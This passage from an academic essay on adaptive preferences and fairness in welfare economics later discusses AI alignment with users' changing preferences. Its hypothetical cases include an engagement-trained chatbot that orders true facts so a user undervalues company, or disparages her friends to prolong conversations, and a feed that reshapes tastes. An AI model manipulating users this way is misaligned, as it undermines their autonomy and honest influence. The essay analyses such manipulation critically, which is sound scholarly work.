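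Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum of utilities that he wanted society to maximise, even if they would survive the correction of every error of fact and reasoning. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. Sadists remain members of the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count in deciding what the community should do. This exclusion goes beyond preference autonomy, since a sadist may have all the facts and really want other people to suffer.

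This rule is less necessary for equivalent income and the envy test, because both use only how people rank bundles for themselves. Bea's wish that Ana had less does not affect either result. Objectionable preferences could still matter if a bundle included something like power over other people.

Goodin contrasts two ways of dealing with objectionable preferences. An output filter lets every preference count but blocks certain results, as rights usually do. An input filter keeps certain preferences out of the calculation. Suppose officials adopt an output filter that forbids making anyone pay a person who has more company than they do. This stops the transfer of 1.25 from the adapted Bea to Ana, but Ana still owes Bea nothing, and officials still use Bea's weight of 1/2 to decide whether a programme to reduce her isolation is worth its cost. An input filter that restored her weight to 1 would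 change all these results.

### Removing preferences because of their origin

If Bea knows the facts, reasons well and still cares less about company because isolation changed her, the corrections described so far leave her weight at 1/2. Only a rule about where preferences come from would change that weight. Such a rule might disregard the effects of deprivation, or of a product designed to hold a user's attention.

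Goodin seems willing to go this far. He includes adaptive preferences among the cases in which people judge their own interests badly, along with decisions that involve probabilities or the distant future. He thinks public officials can often judge better in these cases because they have no personal stake. A person who fails to keep a resolution may save face by deciding that it never mattered, but an official has no such motive. Elections are supposed to keep the officials honest. That check is weaker if most voters have adapted too, since they may not object when officials neglect something they no longer want.

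A rule that removes preferences because of their origins also has to replace them. Harsanyi can leave a sadistic wish out of a sum, but an evaluator cannot calculate Bea's equivalent income without some weight on company. The evaluator could use her old weight of 1, or estimate what her weight would be now if she had never been isolated. Tastes change with age, so the estimate might be lower than 1. If it is 0.8, her equivalent income is 11.5 and she is worse off than Ana, but if it is 0.7, her equivalent income is 12.3 and Ana is worse off. No one could estimate the weight precisely enough to determine which of them is worse off.

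The table shows what each correction does under different explanations of why Bea appears to care less about company. It assumes that her weight on company would have stayed at 1 without isolation.

| Why Bea appears to care less | Equivalent income, uncorrected | With facts corrected | With the effects of isolation removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrongly thinks company would do nothing for her | 20 | 10 | 10 |
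| Isolation lowered her weight to 1/2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Isolation taught her that she enjoys solitude, and her weight is now 1/2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10 |

The last result looks wrong. Because she was alone, Bea learned something true about herself, and a rule that removes everything isolation caused will remove that lesson too. To keep it, the evaluator has to separate influences that improve a person's judgment from those that damage it, and knowing that isolation caused the change is not enough to do this.

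The choice of which influences to remove is therefore a value judgment. Almost nobody would want to remove the effects of friendship or education entirely. Adler and Decancq accept that what laundering should involve is open to ethical debate, and they allow that it might cover sadistic preferences as well as misinformation and inconsistency. A defender of laundering can fairly reply that refusing to launder is also a value judgment, because it lets Bea's isolation reduce what others owe her. But the defender then loses the main attraction of laundering, which was that the standard of correction would come from Bea herself.

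### The inner rational agent

Another objection applies even to the milder corrections. Behavioural economists have found that people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as which option is the default. Many respond by trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. Thoma (2020), discussing a book by the economist Robert Sugden, says this work assumes that economists can attribute hidden, consistent preferences to people, even if their behaviour does not show them, and use these preferences to measure their welfare.

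Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes the person's errors, and the economist tries to work out what the agent inside wants. Infante and colleagues find this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic.

Suppose Bea chooses company when a neighbour knocks and solitude when nobody does. Both choices depend on her surroundings, because an empty hallway can also make staying in feel natural. An economist might treat the knock as a distraction and ask what she would choose without it, but that answer would still reflect her surroundings. Even with perfect memory, attention and logic, she could not work out from these alone how much an evening with friends is worth. If nothing else in her mind settles the question,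 there is no hidden value for the economist to find.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman divides the critique by Infante and colleagues into three claims and questions each of them. The claims are that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence of what those preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. Infante and colleagues replied in *'On the Econ within'*, where they clarified their target and acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

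One can also defend purification without assuming an inner agent, by treating the corrected preferences as a standard for judging a person's actual ones. *The Econ within or the Econ above* examines an account of this kind based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Similarly, we can say what the right answer to a sum is without supposing that someone who got it wrong has an inner agent who got it right. The comparison works well for Ron's medicine but less well for the weight Bea gives to company, because several weights could fit equally well with her other beliefs and desires.

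### Evidence from choices and satisfaction

Applying these ideas requires inferring preferences from data, and who counts as worst off might depend on the data used. Akay, Bargain and Jara (2019), in *"Fair" Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes*, tested this for preferences between income and free time. They used 4,549 yearly observations of single people aged 18 to 64 from the British Household Panel Survey from 1996 to 2005.

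They estimated each person's preferences in two ways. The first used the hours people worked, on the assumption that they had chosen the best available combination of income and leisure. The second used people's reported satisfaction with their income and their leisure, weighted by how strongly each predicted overall life satisfaction. Both estimates allowed preferences to vary with characteristics such as age, education and some personality traits.

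Akay and colleagues then ranked people by two measures from the theory of fair allocation. The "rent" measure is the unearned income that would leave a person as well off as they are now if work paid nothing. The "wage" measure is the hourly wage that would leave them equally well off if they had no other income.

| | Rent measure | Wage measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.92 | 0.76 |
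| Share of observations with no statistically significant difference in rank | 77% | 65% |
| Overlap between the two groups ranked as the worst-off fifth | 80% | 63% |

The two kinds of data agree fairly well, especially on the rent measure. But a fifth of the people whom one method places in the worst-off group are not in the other method's worst-off group, and on the wage measure the share is more than a third. This would matter a great deal under a leximin rule. The level of agreement also depends on which satisfaction question the researchers use. When Akay and colleagues used satisfaction with life as a whole instead of satisfaction with income and leisure, the correlation on the rent measure fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

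The two methods differ systematically in whom they count as worst off. On the rent measure, men made up 34% of the worst-off fifth when the researchers inferred preferences from choices and 48% when they inferred them from satisfaction scores. Londoners' share rose from 7% to 14%. Men tended to work longer hours than their satisfaction scores suggested they preferred, so the choice-based method treated them as people who did not much mind working.

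Akay and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation. People may face constraints, such as a lack of jobs or affordable childcare, that make their hours a poor guide to what they want. They may make mistakes, or they may have goals other than their own satisfaction, such as fulfilling a duty to support relatives. The data cannot separate these explanations, which call for different corrections. A mother who works little because she can't afford childcare has not shown a strong taste for leisure, while a man who works long hours to support his parents may be doing what he wants on reflection.

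Even if the methods agreed, the preferences might still need laundering. If deprivation had lowered both what people try to get and what satisfies them, their choices and their satisfaction could both reflect the adapted preference. The study also left out disabled people and active job seekers, for whom this possibility may matter most.

### AI systems that act on informed preferences

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act reliably on human values, have considered a similar correction. In the usual approach, a system learns people's preferences from their choices or ratings and then tries to satisfy those preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this approach generally assumes preferences stay the same, although people learn, reflect and adapt to their surroundings.

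The system could instead aim at what the person would want if better informed. If Bea is still finding out what she likes, the system can treat her as having an underlying preference that neither of them fully knows yet. If she has false beliefs, it can estimate what she would want without them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the idea might extend to what she would want after thinking harder about her values.

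They regard this as only a partial solution, because some changes in what people value do not come from learning or reasoning. A person's informed preferences may drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, without becoming better informed. A system that serves whatever the person currently wants may also shift those wants in undesirable ways. To avoid this, its designers would have to say which changes are legitimate. Combining a person's past, present and future preferences would require deciding how much each should count. Evaluators face the same choice in deciding whether to use Bea's old weight of 1 or her present weight of 1/2.

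Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning an assistant with standards, negotiated by the people affected, for how a good assistant should behave. These standards could limit how an assistant tries to change Bea's mind, but they would not determine which of her weights a fairness criterion should use.

Another difficulty arises when the AI system both estimates what an informed person would want and supplies the information. Suppose Bea asks a chatbot about her ten neighbours, five of whom are good company, and stops reading after five descriptions. If the chatbot describes the five dull ones first, everything she reads is true, but she still concludes that company is not worth the trouble. A system whose training rewards longer conversations could learn to answer this way without anyone intending it. Asking for full information would help only if Bea read all of it, and even then the order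 might affect her.

An evaluator also cannot easily check the adviser against the preferences Bea would have if she were informed. Harsanyi notes that anyone estimating another person's informed preferences must rely on the best information they have, so evaluators with different information can reach different results. If the chatbot makes the estimate, its errors about Bea's neighbours become part of the standard for judging her preferences. Goodin's case for letting officials judge other people's interests relied on the officials having no personal stake, but a company that earns more when Bea stays at home has one.

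Independent advisers could give Bea the same facts in several orders and see which of her rankings stayed the same. She would presumably always rank Carl's bundle above her own, since he has more of both income and company. She might rank Ana's above her own after some orders and below it after others, and the evaluator would then have no single corrected weight to use.

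## The case for ranking people only where their preferences agree

An evaluator who has no single corrected weight for Bea could still use the comparisons that come out the same under all her possible weights. Bea would rather have Carl's bundle than her own whether her weight on company is 1 or 1/2, so the evaluator can rank those two bundles without deciding which weight is right. The two weights give different rankings for Ana's bundle, and the evaluator could leave that comparison open. Bea's preferences would then be incomplete, meaning that some pairs of bundles are unranked.

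### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule of this kind for people whose choices conflict. They describe each choice situation by the options available and by a frame, meaning a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner does not treat as relevant to how good the outcome is. Frames include which option is the default, how someone presents the options, and the time at which the person chooses. The rule works in four steps:

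1. The evaluator lists the choice situations, each made up of a set of options and a frame.
2. The evaluator finds out what the person would choose in each.
3. The evaluator removes any situations in which the choice is a poor guide, for example because they confuse or manipulate the person.
4. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the frame.

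Suppose a person chooses fruit on Monday for Tuesday's lunch, but chooses cake when Tuesday comes. The two choices differ only in their timing, so neither fruit nor cake counts as better. If the person would never choose to skip lunch when fruit or cake is available, both count as better than no lunch.

The rule never ranks options in a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs are circular. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. Offered all three, the person has to choose one, say B. But A was also available, so the rule could not have ranked A above B. When a person chooses an option in a situation the evaluator accepts, the rule also never ranks another available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks only some of the pairs that theirs does.

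In one example, a person consumes two goods, and seeing an arbitrary number beforehand changes the weight d that they put on the second. The person ranks bundles (y, z) by u(y) + d × v(z). This score is linear in d, so the evaluator needs to check only the lowest and highest values of d. If the person ranks two bundles the same way at both values, they also rank them that way at every value in between.

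### Before and after as two frames

Bea's case has the same mathematical form because the logarithm of her score is ln y + w ln c. An evaluator could treat her rankings before and after isolation, or before and after she started using a chatbot, as two frames. This extends Bernheim and Rangel's theory, which they apply to things like arbitrary numbers and impatience rather than to lasting changes in what a person wants.

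The extension is open to question because of how they separate frames from outcomes. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the outcome. They also treat hunger as part of the outcome, and isolation may be similar. If years alone have made an evening with friends more tiring for Bea, her old ranking concerned a different experience and doesn't conflict with her new one. Treating the two rankings as frames makes more sense if the evenings would be as good for her as before and only her judgment of them has changed.

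The economics of advertising offers a precedent. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) studied advertising that changes consumers' tastes and concluded that markets produce too much of it, even by the tastes people have afterwards. Shapiro (1980), in a comment of the same title, replied that this argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Their argument assumes that goods were already distributed efficiently according to tastes people had not yet acquired, and so leaves out some of the gains from advertising.

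*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a similar test for AI systems that change what their users want. A system's policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function, or set of wants, that the person might have. Suppose Bea starts with Ana's bundle, (12, 1), and a chatbot halves her weight on company while moving her to (20, 0.5). The chatbot fails the test because her score falls from 12 to 10 by her old weight. If it moves her to (22, 0.6) instead, it passes, because her score rises to 13.2 by her old weight and 17.0 by her new one. The test therefore allows a system to change people's preferences if it leaves them no worse off by either the old preferences or the new ones.

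### Bounds on equivalent income

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one person's options. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution* (Fleurbaey and Schokkaert 2013) extends it to comparisons between people. As with complete preferences, the extended rule can apply dominance only along a single path of ever larger bundles. In our example, that path is the set of bundles at the reference level, c = 1, where income alone determines who is better off.

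Bea's equivalent income is now a range, with a lower bound of 10 and an upper bound of 14.1. In both frames, she prefers her present bundle to all the company she wants with an income below 10, but would give up her bundle for all that company with an income above 14.1. For incomes in between, her preference depends on the frame. Ana is already at c = 1, so both of her bounds are 12 regardless of her weight.

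The basic rule ranks one person above another if the first person's lower bound is higher than the second person's upper bound. To see why, suppose Ana's income were 15. She would prefer her own bundle to (14.5, 1), while Bea would prefer (14.5, 1) to her own bundle in both frames. A person with (14.5, 1) is equally well off whether she has Ana's preferences or Bea's, so Ana must be better off than Bea. With Ana's actual income of 12, no bundle on the path allows this comparison, so the rule doesn't rank them.

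The basic rule doesn't rank Bea against Carl either, because his weight has stayed at 1 and his equivalent income of 13.2 also lies between her bounds. This seems too cautious, since he has more of both goods and she would swap with him in either frame.

### The safety principles

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert offer two ways to rank more people without settling anyone's preferences. One is the safety principle: if settling one person's preferences could be enough to show that they are worse off, the evaluator already treats them as worse off. This means that the person with the smaller lower bound counts as worse off. Bea's lower bound is 10 and Ana's is 12, so Bea counts as worse off.

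The argument for the principle rests on comparing two mistakes the evaluator could make. If the evaluator gives priority to Bea and her equivalent income is really 14.1, Ana is wrongly passed over with 12. The other mistake is to give priority to Ana when Bea's equivalent income is really 10, which passes over someone worse off than Ana.

But settling Bea's preferences could also show that she is better off than Ana. The stricter variant, the super safety principle, leaves such cases unranked. It ranks one person above another only if both of the first person's bounds are at least as high as the second person's, and at least one is higher. The table adds Carl, whose weight a chatbot has lowered from 1 to 0.8, giving him bounds of 13.2 and 14.6.

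| Rule | When the first person is better off | Ana (12 and 12) and Bea (10 and 14.1) | Carl (13.2 and 14.6) and Bea (10 and 14.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Lower bound above the other's upper bound | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Safety principle | Lower bound above the other's lower bound | Bea is worse off | Bea is worse off |
| Super safety principle | Both bounds at least as high, and one higher | Not ranked | Bea is worse off |

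Fleurbaey and Schokkaert also rank whole allocations. By their basic result, a change is an improvement if the smallest lower bound after it is above the smallest upper bound before it. No transfer of income between Ana and Bea can meet this condition, because the smallest upper bound is Ana's 12 and any transfer would leave one of the women with a lower bound below that. They note that an evaluator could instead compare allocations by their smallest lower bounds alone. The evaluator would then transfer 1.33 from Ana to Bea, as if isolation had never changed Bea's weight.

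Using the lower bound means using the highest weight a person has put on company in any accepted frame. This protects people who have learned to want less, but it also gives Bea her old weight of 1 even if isolation taught her that she enjoys solitude. It also increases the claims of people who have learned from a product to want more. Suppose an app that shows Bea other people's parties raises her weight from 1 to 2. Her lower bound falls to 5, and Ana owes her 5.6 instead of 1.33. Dworkin's objection to compensating people for expensive tastes applies here, although Bea could reply that she didn't choose this taste.

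### The Dutch survey

Bounds can also arise without any change in preferences, because a person may be unable to say which of two lives is better. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) studied how often this happens, using a February 2022 survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. The method comes from *Non-parametric well-being comparisons* (Decancq and Nys), which used 2,260 respondents in the United States to test a cautious rule for comparing people.

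Each Dutch respondent saw their monthly income and their scores for health and social relations, and could correct them. They then chose between their present life and an imaginary one with perfect health and social relations but half their income. If they chose the imaginary life, its income dropped to a quarter of theirs in the next question, and if they chose their present life, it rose to three quarters. Each answer halved the range in which their equivalent income could lie. The questions stopped after ten rounds, or as soon as the respondent answered "I don't know".

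Twenty-six percent of respondents gave that answer. They took longer over the question than people who made a choice, and people in worse health were more likely to give it, which suggests that they found the choice difficult rather than that they were careless. Most other respondents ended with a range of a few euros. The basic rule could rank about 88 percent of all pairs of people, so comparisons can still be common when preferences are incomplete.

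The remaining pairs matter a great deal for identifying the worst off. Of the people in the bottom tenth by their lower bounds, only 42 percent were also in the bottom tenth by their upper bounds, and about 11 percent were in the top tenth by that measure.

| Bottom tenth, ranked by | Average monthly income | Share who answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | €1,606 | 65% |
| Midpoint | €1,111 | 32% |
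| Upper bound | €1,075 | 20% |

The average income in the whole sample was about €1,800. Burone and Decancq conclude that the safety principle gives people with the most incomplete preferences priority over people who are clearly badly off. They add that people might learn to answer "I don't know" if doing so made them look worse off.

This is a serious objection, but the survey method probably exaggerates the problem. If Bea answered "I don't know" to the first question, the survey would ask her nothing more and record bounds of 0 and 20, even if she was sure that an income of 5 was too little and 18 more than enough. About 5 percent of respondents stopped at the first question, and all of them received a lower bound of zero. A survey that kept asking after the first "I don't know" would give narrower bounds and might move some of these people out of the bottom tenth.

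The survey also measured hesitation only once, so it doesn't show how far people's rankings change over time. Bea might answer all ten questions firmly before her isolation and again after it. Her first answers would put her close to 10 and her second close to 14.1, with almost no range around either figure. To find her bounds, researchers would have to question her at both times.

### Combining the bounds

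Officials often need a complete ranking, for instance to decide who qualifies for help. Burone and Decancq prove that a measure of well-being that meets four requirements must be a weighted average of the two bounds:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

Here α is a number from 0 to 1, the same for everyone. One of the requirements already assumes that a rise in one bound can offset a fall in the other at a constant rate, so the form of the result is not surprising. More importantly, none of the requirements determines α. If α is 0, Bea counts as having 10, as under the safety principle. If α is 1/2, she counts as having about 12.07, and Ana counts as very slightly worse off than Bea. The ranking reverses when α is about 0.48.

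So an evaluator who wants a complete ranking faces much the same choice as one who picks a single weight for Bea. Burone and Decancq suggest two ways to limit that choice. Officials could give priority to people who are among the worst off by both bounds, or they could require rankings to hold only over a narrower range of α, such as 0.25 to 0.5, but neither approach would settle the comparison between Ana and Bea.

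The basic rule leaves some comparisons unresolved, even if a complete ranking isn't needed. With weights of 1 and 1/2, a person with an income of 60 and a company level of 0.1 has an equivalent income bounded by 6 and 19, so the rule can't rank them against anyone whose equivalent income lies between these figures. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert cite examples by the economist Michael Mandler in which slight differences between frames make every allocation Pareto optimal, so no change counts as an improvement for everyone. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that an analyst can learn more about a person's welfare from their choices with a good model of how their attention goes wrong. In Bea's case, the analyst would first have to know that her change of weight was a mistake.

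### Adaptation with no second frame

If Bea had been isolated since childhood, her weight might always have been 1/2. Both of her bounds would be 14.1, and all three rules would rank Ana as worse off. Her preferences would look complete and consistent because she had never wanted anything else. The same problem arises for the girl who never wished to go to school. Rules that rely on disagreement between a person's rankings can miss the longest-lasting deprivation, and when they do, they give a definite ranking instead of leaving the comparison open.

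The evaluator could add a frame by estimating what Bea would want if she had grown up with company. Similarly, when nearly all of a person's choices are unreliable, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is not impaired. But dementia damages a person's ability to understand the options, whereas Bea may understand hers perfectly well. Using other people's weights for her would also bring back the problems of laundering and of a common standard.

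### Which frames count

Even with two frames, the evaluator has to decide whether to accept both. Accepting only Bea's later ranking gives her an equivalent income of 14.1, as if the evaluator had taken her preferences as given. Accepting only the earlier one gives 10, as if the evaluator had laundered them. Adding frames can widen the bounds but cannot narrow them.

Asking Bea herself which ranking should count may not settle the question, because her preferences about how her preferences change may themselves depend on when she is asked. Before her isolation, she might ask the evaluator to ignore any later loss of interest in company, and afterwards to ignore her old longing for it. Bernheim and Rangel argue more generally that a choice between two earlier choices is just another choice in another frame, and that giving it special authority needs a separate justification.

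Their own main reason for disregarding a choice situation is that the person misperceived the options. They imagine someone who chooses one thing after hearing the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. They argue similarly that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when drug-related cues are present, so evaluators should rely on choices made away from those cues. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns that brain data cannot establish a claim about welfare without a value judgment.

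If Bea understands both bundles, the evaluator has no reason to remove either ranking for misperception, but might have reason to remove one for manipulation. Suppose her chatbot kept her talking by criticizing her friends whenever she mentioned them. The evaluator could discard the ranking she formed in those conversations, even if everything the chatbot told her was true. That decision would depend on how the chatbot changed her mind, and this information isn't in either ranking.

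## The case for judging how preferences were formed

To discard the ranking Bea formed while her chatbot criticized her friends, an evaluator needs a reason that would also apply to other people. One possible reason is that preferences should count in a fairness ranking only if they arose under acceptable conditions. On this view, nothing is wrong with wanting solitude, but that preference may count for one person and not for another because they acquired it in different ways.

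Philosophers disagree about which conditions are acceptable, and three versions of Bea help to compare their tests. All three once put a weight of 1 on company and now put 1/2 on it. Each has the bundle (20, 0.5), and so an equivalent income of 14.1.

- Poor Bea spent years unable to afford the bus into town. By the time her income rose to 20, her friends had drifted away and she had stopped missing them, without noticing the change.
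- App Bea had friends nearby. She chose a companion app, knowing that it might make her want their company less.
- Feed Bea also had friends nearby, but watched a video feed that a company had trained to maximise the time people spend on it. The feed kept showing quiet evenings at home, set to music she loves, and staying in came to feel better than going out.

### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same number of tokens. As with equal budgets in a market, the result passes the envy test. According to a page from Pomona College, Dworkin thought there was no way to say what an equal share of resources is apart from market exchanges like these. Prices depend on bids, which depend on what people want. If deprivation or a feed has changed what some of them want, it has also changed what counts as an equal share.

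Suppose Ana and Bea each have 100 tokens to bid for shares of a total income of 32 and 1.5 units of company. If both give company a weight of 1, each spends half her tokens on it and gets an income of 16 and 0.75 units of company. If Bea's weight has fallen to 1/2, she spends a third of her tokens on company. She then gets an income of about 18.3 and 0.6 units of company, while Ana gets about 13.7 and 0.9. Neither envies the other, but by her old weight Bea would score Ana's bundle at 12.3 and her own at 11.0.

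Dworkin addresses this problem with his principle of authenticity, which requires that people be free, before the auction begins, to form, examine and revise the convictions, attachments and tastes that will guide their bids. He therefore gives special protection to freedoms such as speech, religion and association, which people use to work out what they want.

App Bea meets this condition, since she could hear other views and stop using the app. Poor Bea is a harder case because no law kept her from seeing people, but she couldn't pay the fare. Whether she meets the condition depends on whether freedom of association requires money as well as rights. Feed Bea had all the usual liberties, yet a company chose much of what she saw. The principle applies more clearly to a censor than to a feed that leaves everything else available.

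### Rejecting a preference on learning its history

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher Christman argues that a person's preference is not autonomous if she would feel deeply alienated from it on reflecting on how it came about. She would want to reject the preference, resist it and change it if she could, rather than just mildly regret it. Christman's example is a revolutionary who had suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and who discovers that this is the only reason she is devoted to her cause. If this discovery would lead her to disown the cause, her devotion is not autonomous.

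The test concerns a person's attitude to the preference given its history, not her attitude to the history itself. She can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020) quotes an earlier version of the test, from 1991, which asked whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted it had she paid attention. Someone who fought a strict upbringing but now accepts its results could fail that version and pass the later one.

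Suppose Poor Bea learns why she stopped missing people and is content to stay as she is. She passes, and so does App Bea, who already knew what might happen. Feed Bea feels cheated and wants her old interest in her friends back, so she fails.

Poor Bea's result can be challenged, because Christman excludes reflection under distorting conditions, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave a person few chances to raise questions. Long isolation might be another such condition, since Poor Bea has had nobody to question her.

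Reflection can also mislead people in ordinary conditions. Christman discusses Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin but tells himself he feels only friendly concern, because he thinks he owes fidelity to his estranged wife. His feelings are a better guide to him than his reflections. Feed Bea might likewise disown her taste for staying in, even though it suits her, because everyone around her treats it as a failing.

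### Influences that work only while hidden

Colburn's test is whether an influence is covert, meaning that it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. In Roger Crisp's example, which Colburn uses, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People leave wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it because it is nice. If they learned about the adverts, some would find their own reasons to want it, and others would come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts alone would no longer explain a preference that they sincerely held.

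Colburn (2011) treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is enough. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), he goes further and holds that preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation.

Poor Bea fails this test because she thinks she simply likes quiet, and she could not keep thinking so if she saw that she had only adjusted to a lack of company. Christman would accept her preference even if nobody ever told her this, because his test depends only on how she would react if told. App Bea passes because Colburn allows that a person may openly decide to change and then use covert means, such as asking an expert to alter their wants without revealing how.

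Bea's feed fails the test if the music influences her only while she doesn't notice it. But some feeds may change people even when they know exactly how the feeds work, and those feeds would pass. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that an influence can still be manipulation when the person is aware of it.

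*Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner 2011) replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Poor Bea's case gives this reply some support. Suppose the evaluator uses Bea's old weight of 1 until Bea learns the truth, and then uses her current weight of 1/2 because she keeps it for reasons of her own. Ana owes Bea 1.33 the day before Bea finds out, and Bea owes Ana 1.25 the day after, although neither woman's ranking of the bundles has changed.

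### The options a person had

*Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) sets a standard for the options a person has, but not for which of them she prefers. An evaluator can therefore hold that Poor Bea's circumstances left her without enough autonomy and still accept that someone else could freely choose the same solitary life. Terlazzo wants to criticise injustice without disrespecting the people whose preferences it has affected.

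Poor Bea fails this test even if she deliberately trained herself to need fewer people. Colburn would accept the result of that training, since he counts a hungry person who knowingly cultivates a taste for cheap food as engaging in character planning. App Bea and Feed Bea both pass because they had friends nearby. But an option a person never thinks of is arguably hardly available, so Feed Bea might fail too if her feed crowds out her friends' invitations. The evaluator also has to decide which options are enough, and anyone who draws up a list of capabilities faces a similar question.

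| What the test requires | Poor Bea | App Bea | Feed Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to form and revise convictions | Unclear | Passes | Unclear |
| No alienation on learning the history | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No covert influence | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Adequate options | Fails | Passes | Passes |

App Bea passes every test because she knew the risk and had alternatives. If she had downloaded the app for amusement and changed without noticing, her case would be much closer to Feed Bea's.

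### Injustice and attention

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, suggests that preferences are not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped them in the appropriate way. On this view, the same change in Poor Bea's weight might count against her preference if she was poor because employers had discriminated against her, but not if she was poor because of bad luck.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that some preferences can ground valid consent even though unjust pressure produced them. He imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one because their partner and society punish them for being childless. Caring for the child forces Holt to pay attention to it. Holt comes to see games that had seemed dull as a way of forming a bond, and begins to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to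 have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective.

He contrasts Holt, who was forced into an experience but then left to make up their own mind about it, with someone who becomes selfless because their family punished them for wanting anything. The threat of such punishment leaves a person little room to decide what to want. A society that teaches only one view of what makes life valuable may leave more room, but it withholds the alternative ideas a person needs to use that room.

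This distinction helps remove the effects of isolation without also removing what Bea learned from it, which laundering could not do. If years alone led her to pay close attention to solitude and she found she enjoyed it, her preference can count even though the isolation was unjust. Her preference does not count if she merely stopped wanting things that were painful to want. Feed Bea also paid close attention, but a company selected what she attended to, so she had less chance to see quiet evenings differently.

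### Higher-order preferences and recommender systems

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on two kinds of higher-order preference. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, such as a wish to enjoy exercise. A preference-change preference is about how those preferences are changed. For example, someone might be glad to learn to enjoy exercise by joining a friend's running club, but not through hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to want changes that are free of manipulation, serve their interests and help them achieve their own goals.

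They also point out that laundering already relies on preferences of this kind. Defining someone's true preferences as those they would hold after calm reflection assumes that they want calm reflection to have authority. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. A higher-order preference also shouldn't always win, since a weak one may conflict with something the person wants very much.

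Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems learn these higher-order preferences. They criticise designs that prevent or penalise changes in users' preferences relative to a baseline, such as what users would want had they never used the system, or had it shown them a random selection. Such designs can block changes that users would welcome. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, and a system that kept serving his present tastes would leave them unchanged. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system which could predict a recommendation's effect might ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

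Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could get around the proposal by changing the higher-order preferences first, and then changing the others with permission. An app might persuade Bea that self-sufficient people are admirable, and a month later ask whether she would like to need her friends less.

Most recommenders rely on behaviour, which reveals little about higher-order preferences. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The user may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or looked away because their spouse was talking. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them until the final weeks without being paid to.

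For Brown, authenticity involves acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. Recommender systems can help with self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. But users can also draw the wrong conclusion from recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of where she lives. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim and distances herself from her relatives.

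Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. Explanations would also make it easier to apply the tests of how a preference was formed. Christman's test depends on how Bea would react to the true history of her preference. If even the feed's engineers can't reconstruct that history, she can react only to a guess about it.

### Constructive Alignment

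Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn ideas like these into constraints on AI systems. They assume that AI will inevitably influence what people want, and ask what limits a system should observe while trying to improve a person's well-being. They propose five:

- The system should not put a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values into lasting conflict.
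- The person should endorse the course of events by the preferences they have at the end of it.
- The system should move their preferences only a limited distance from where a baseline policy would have left them.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

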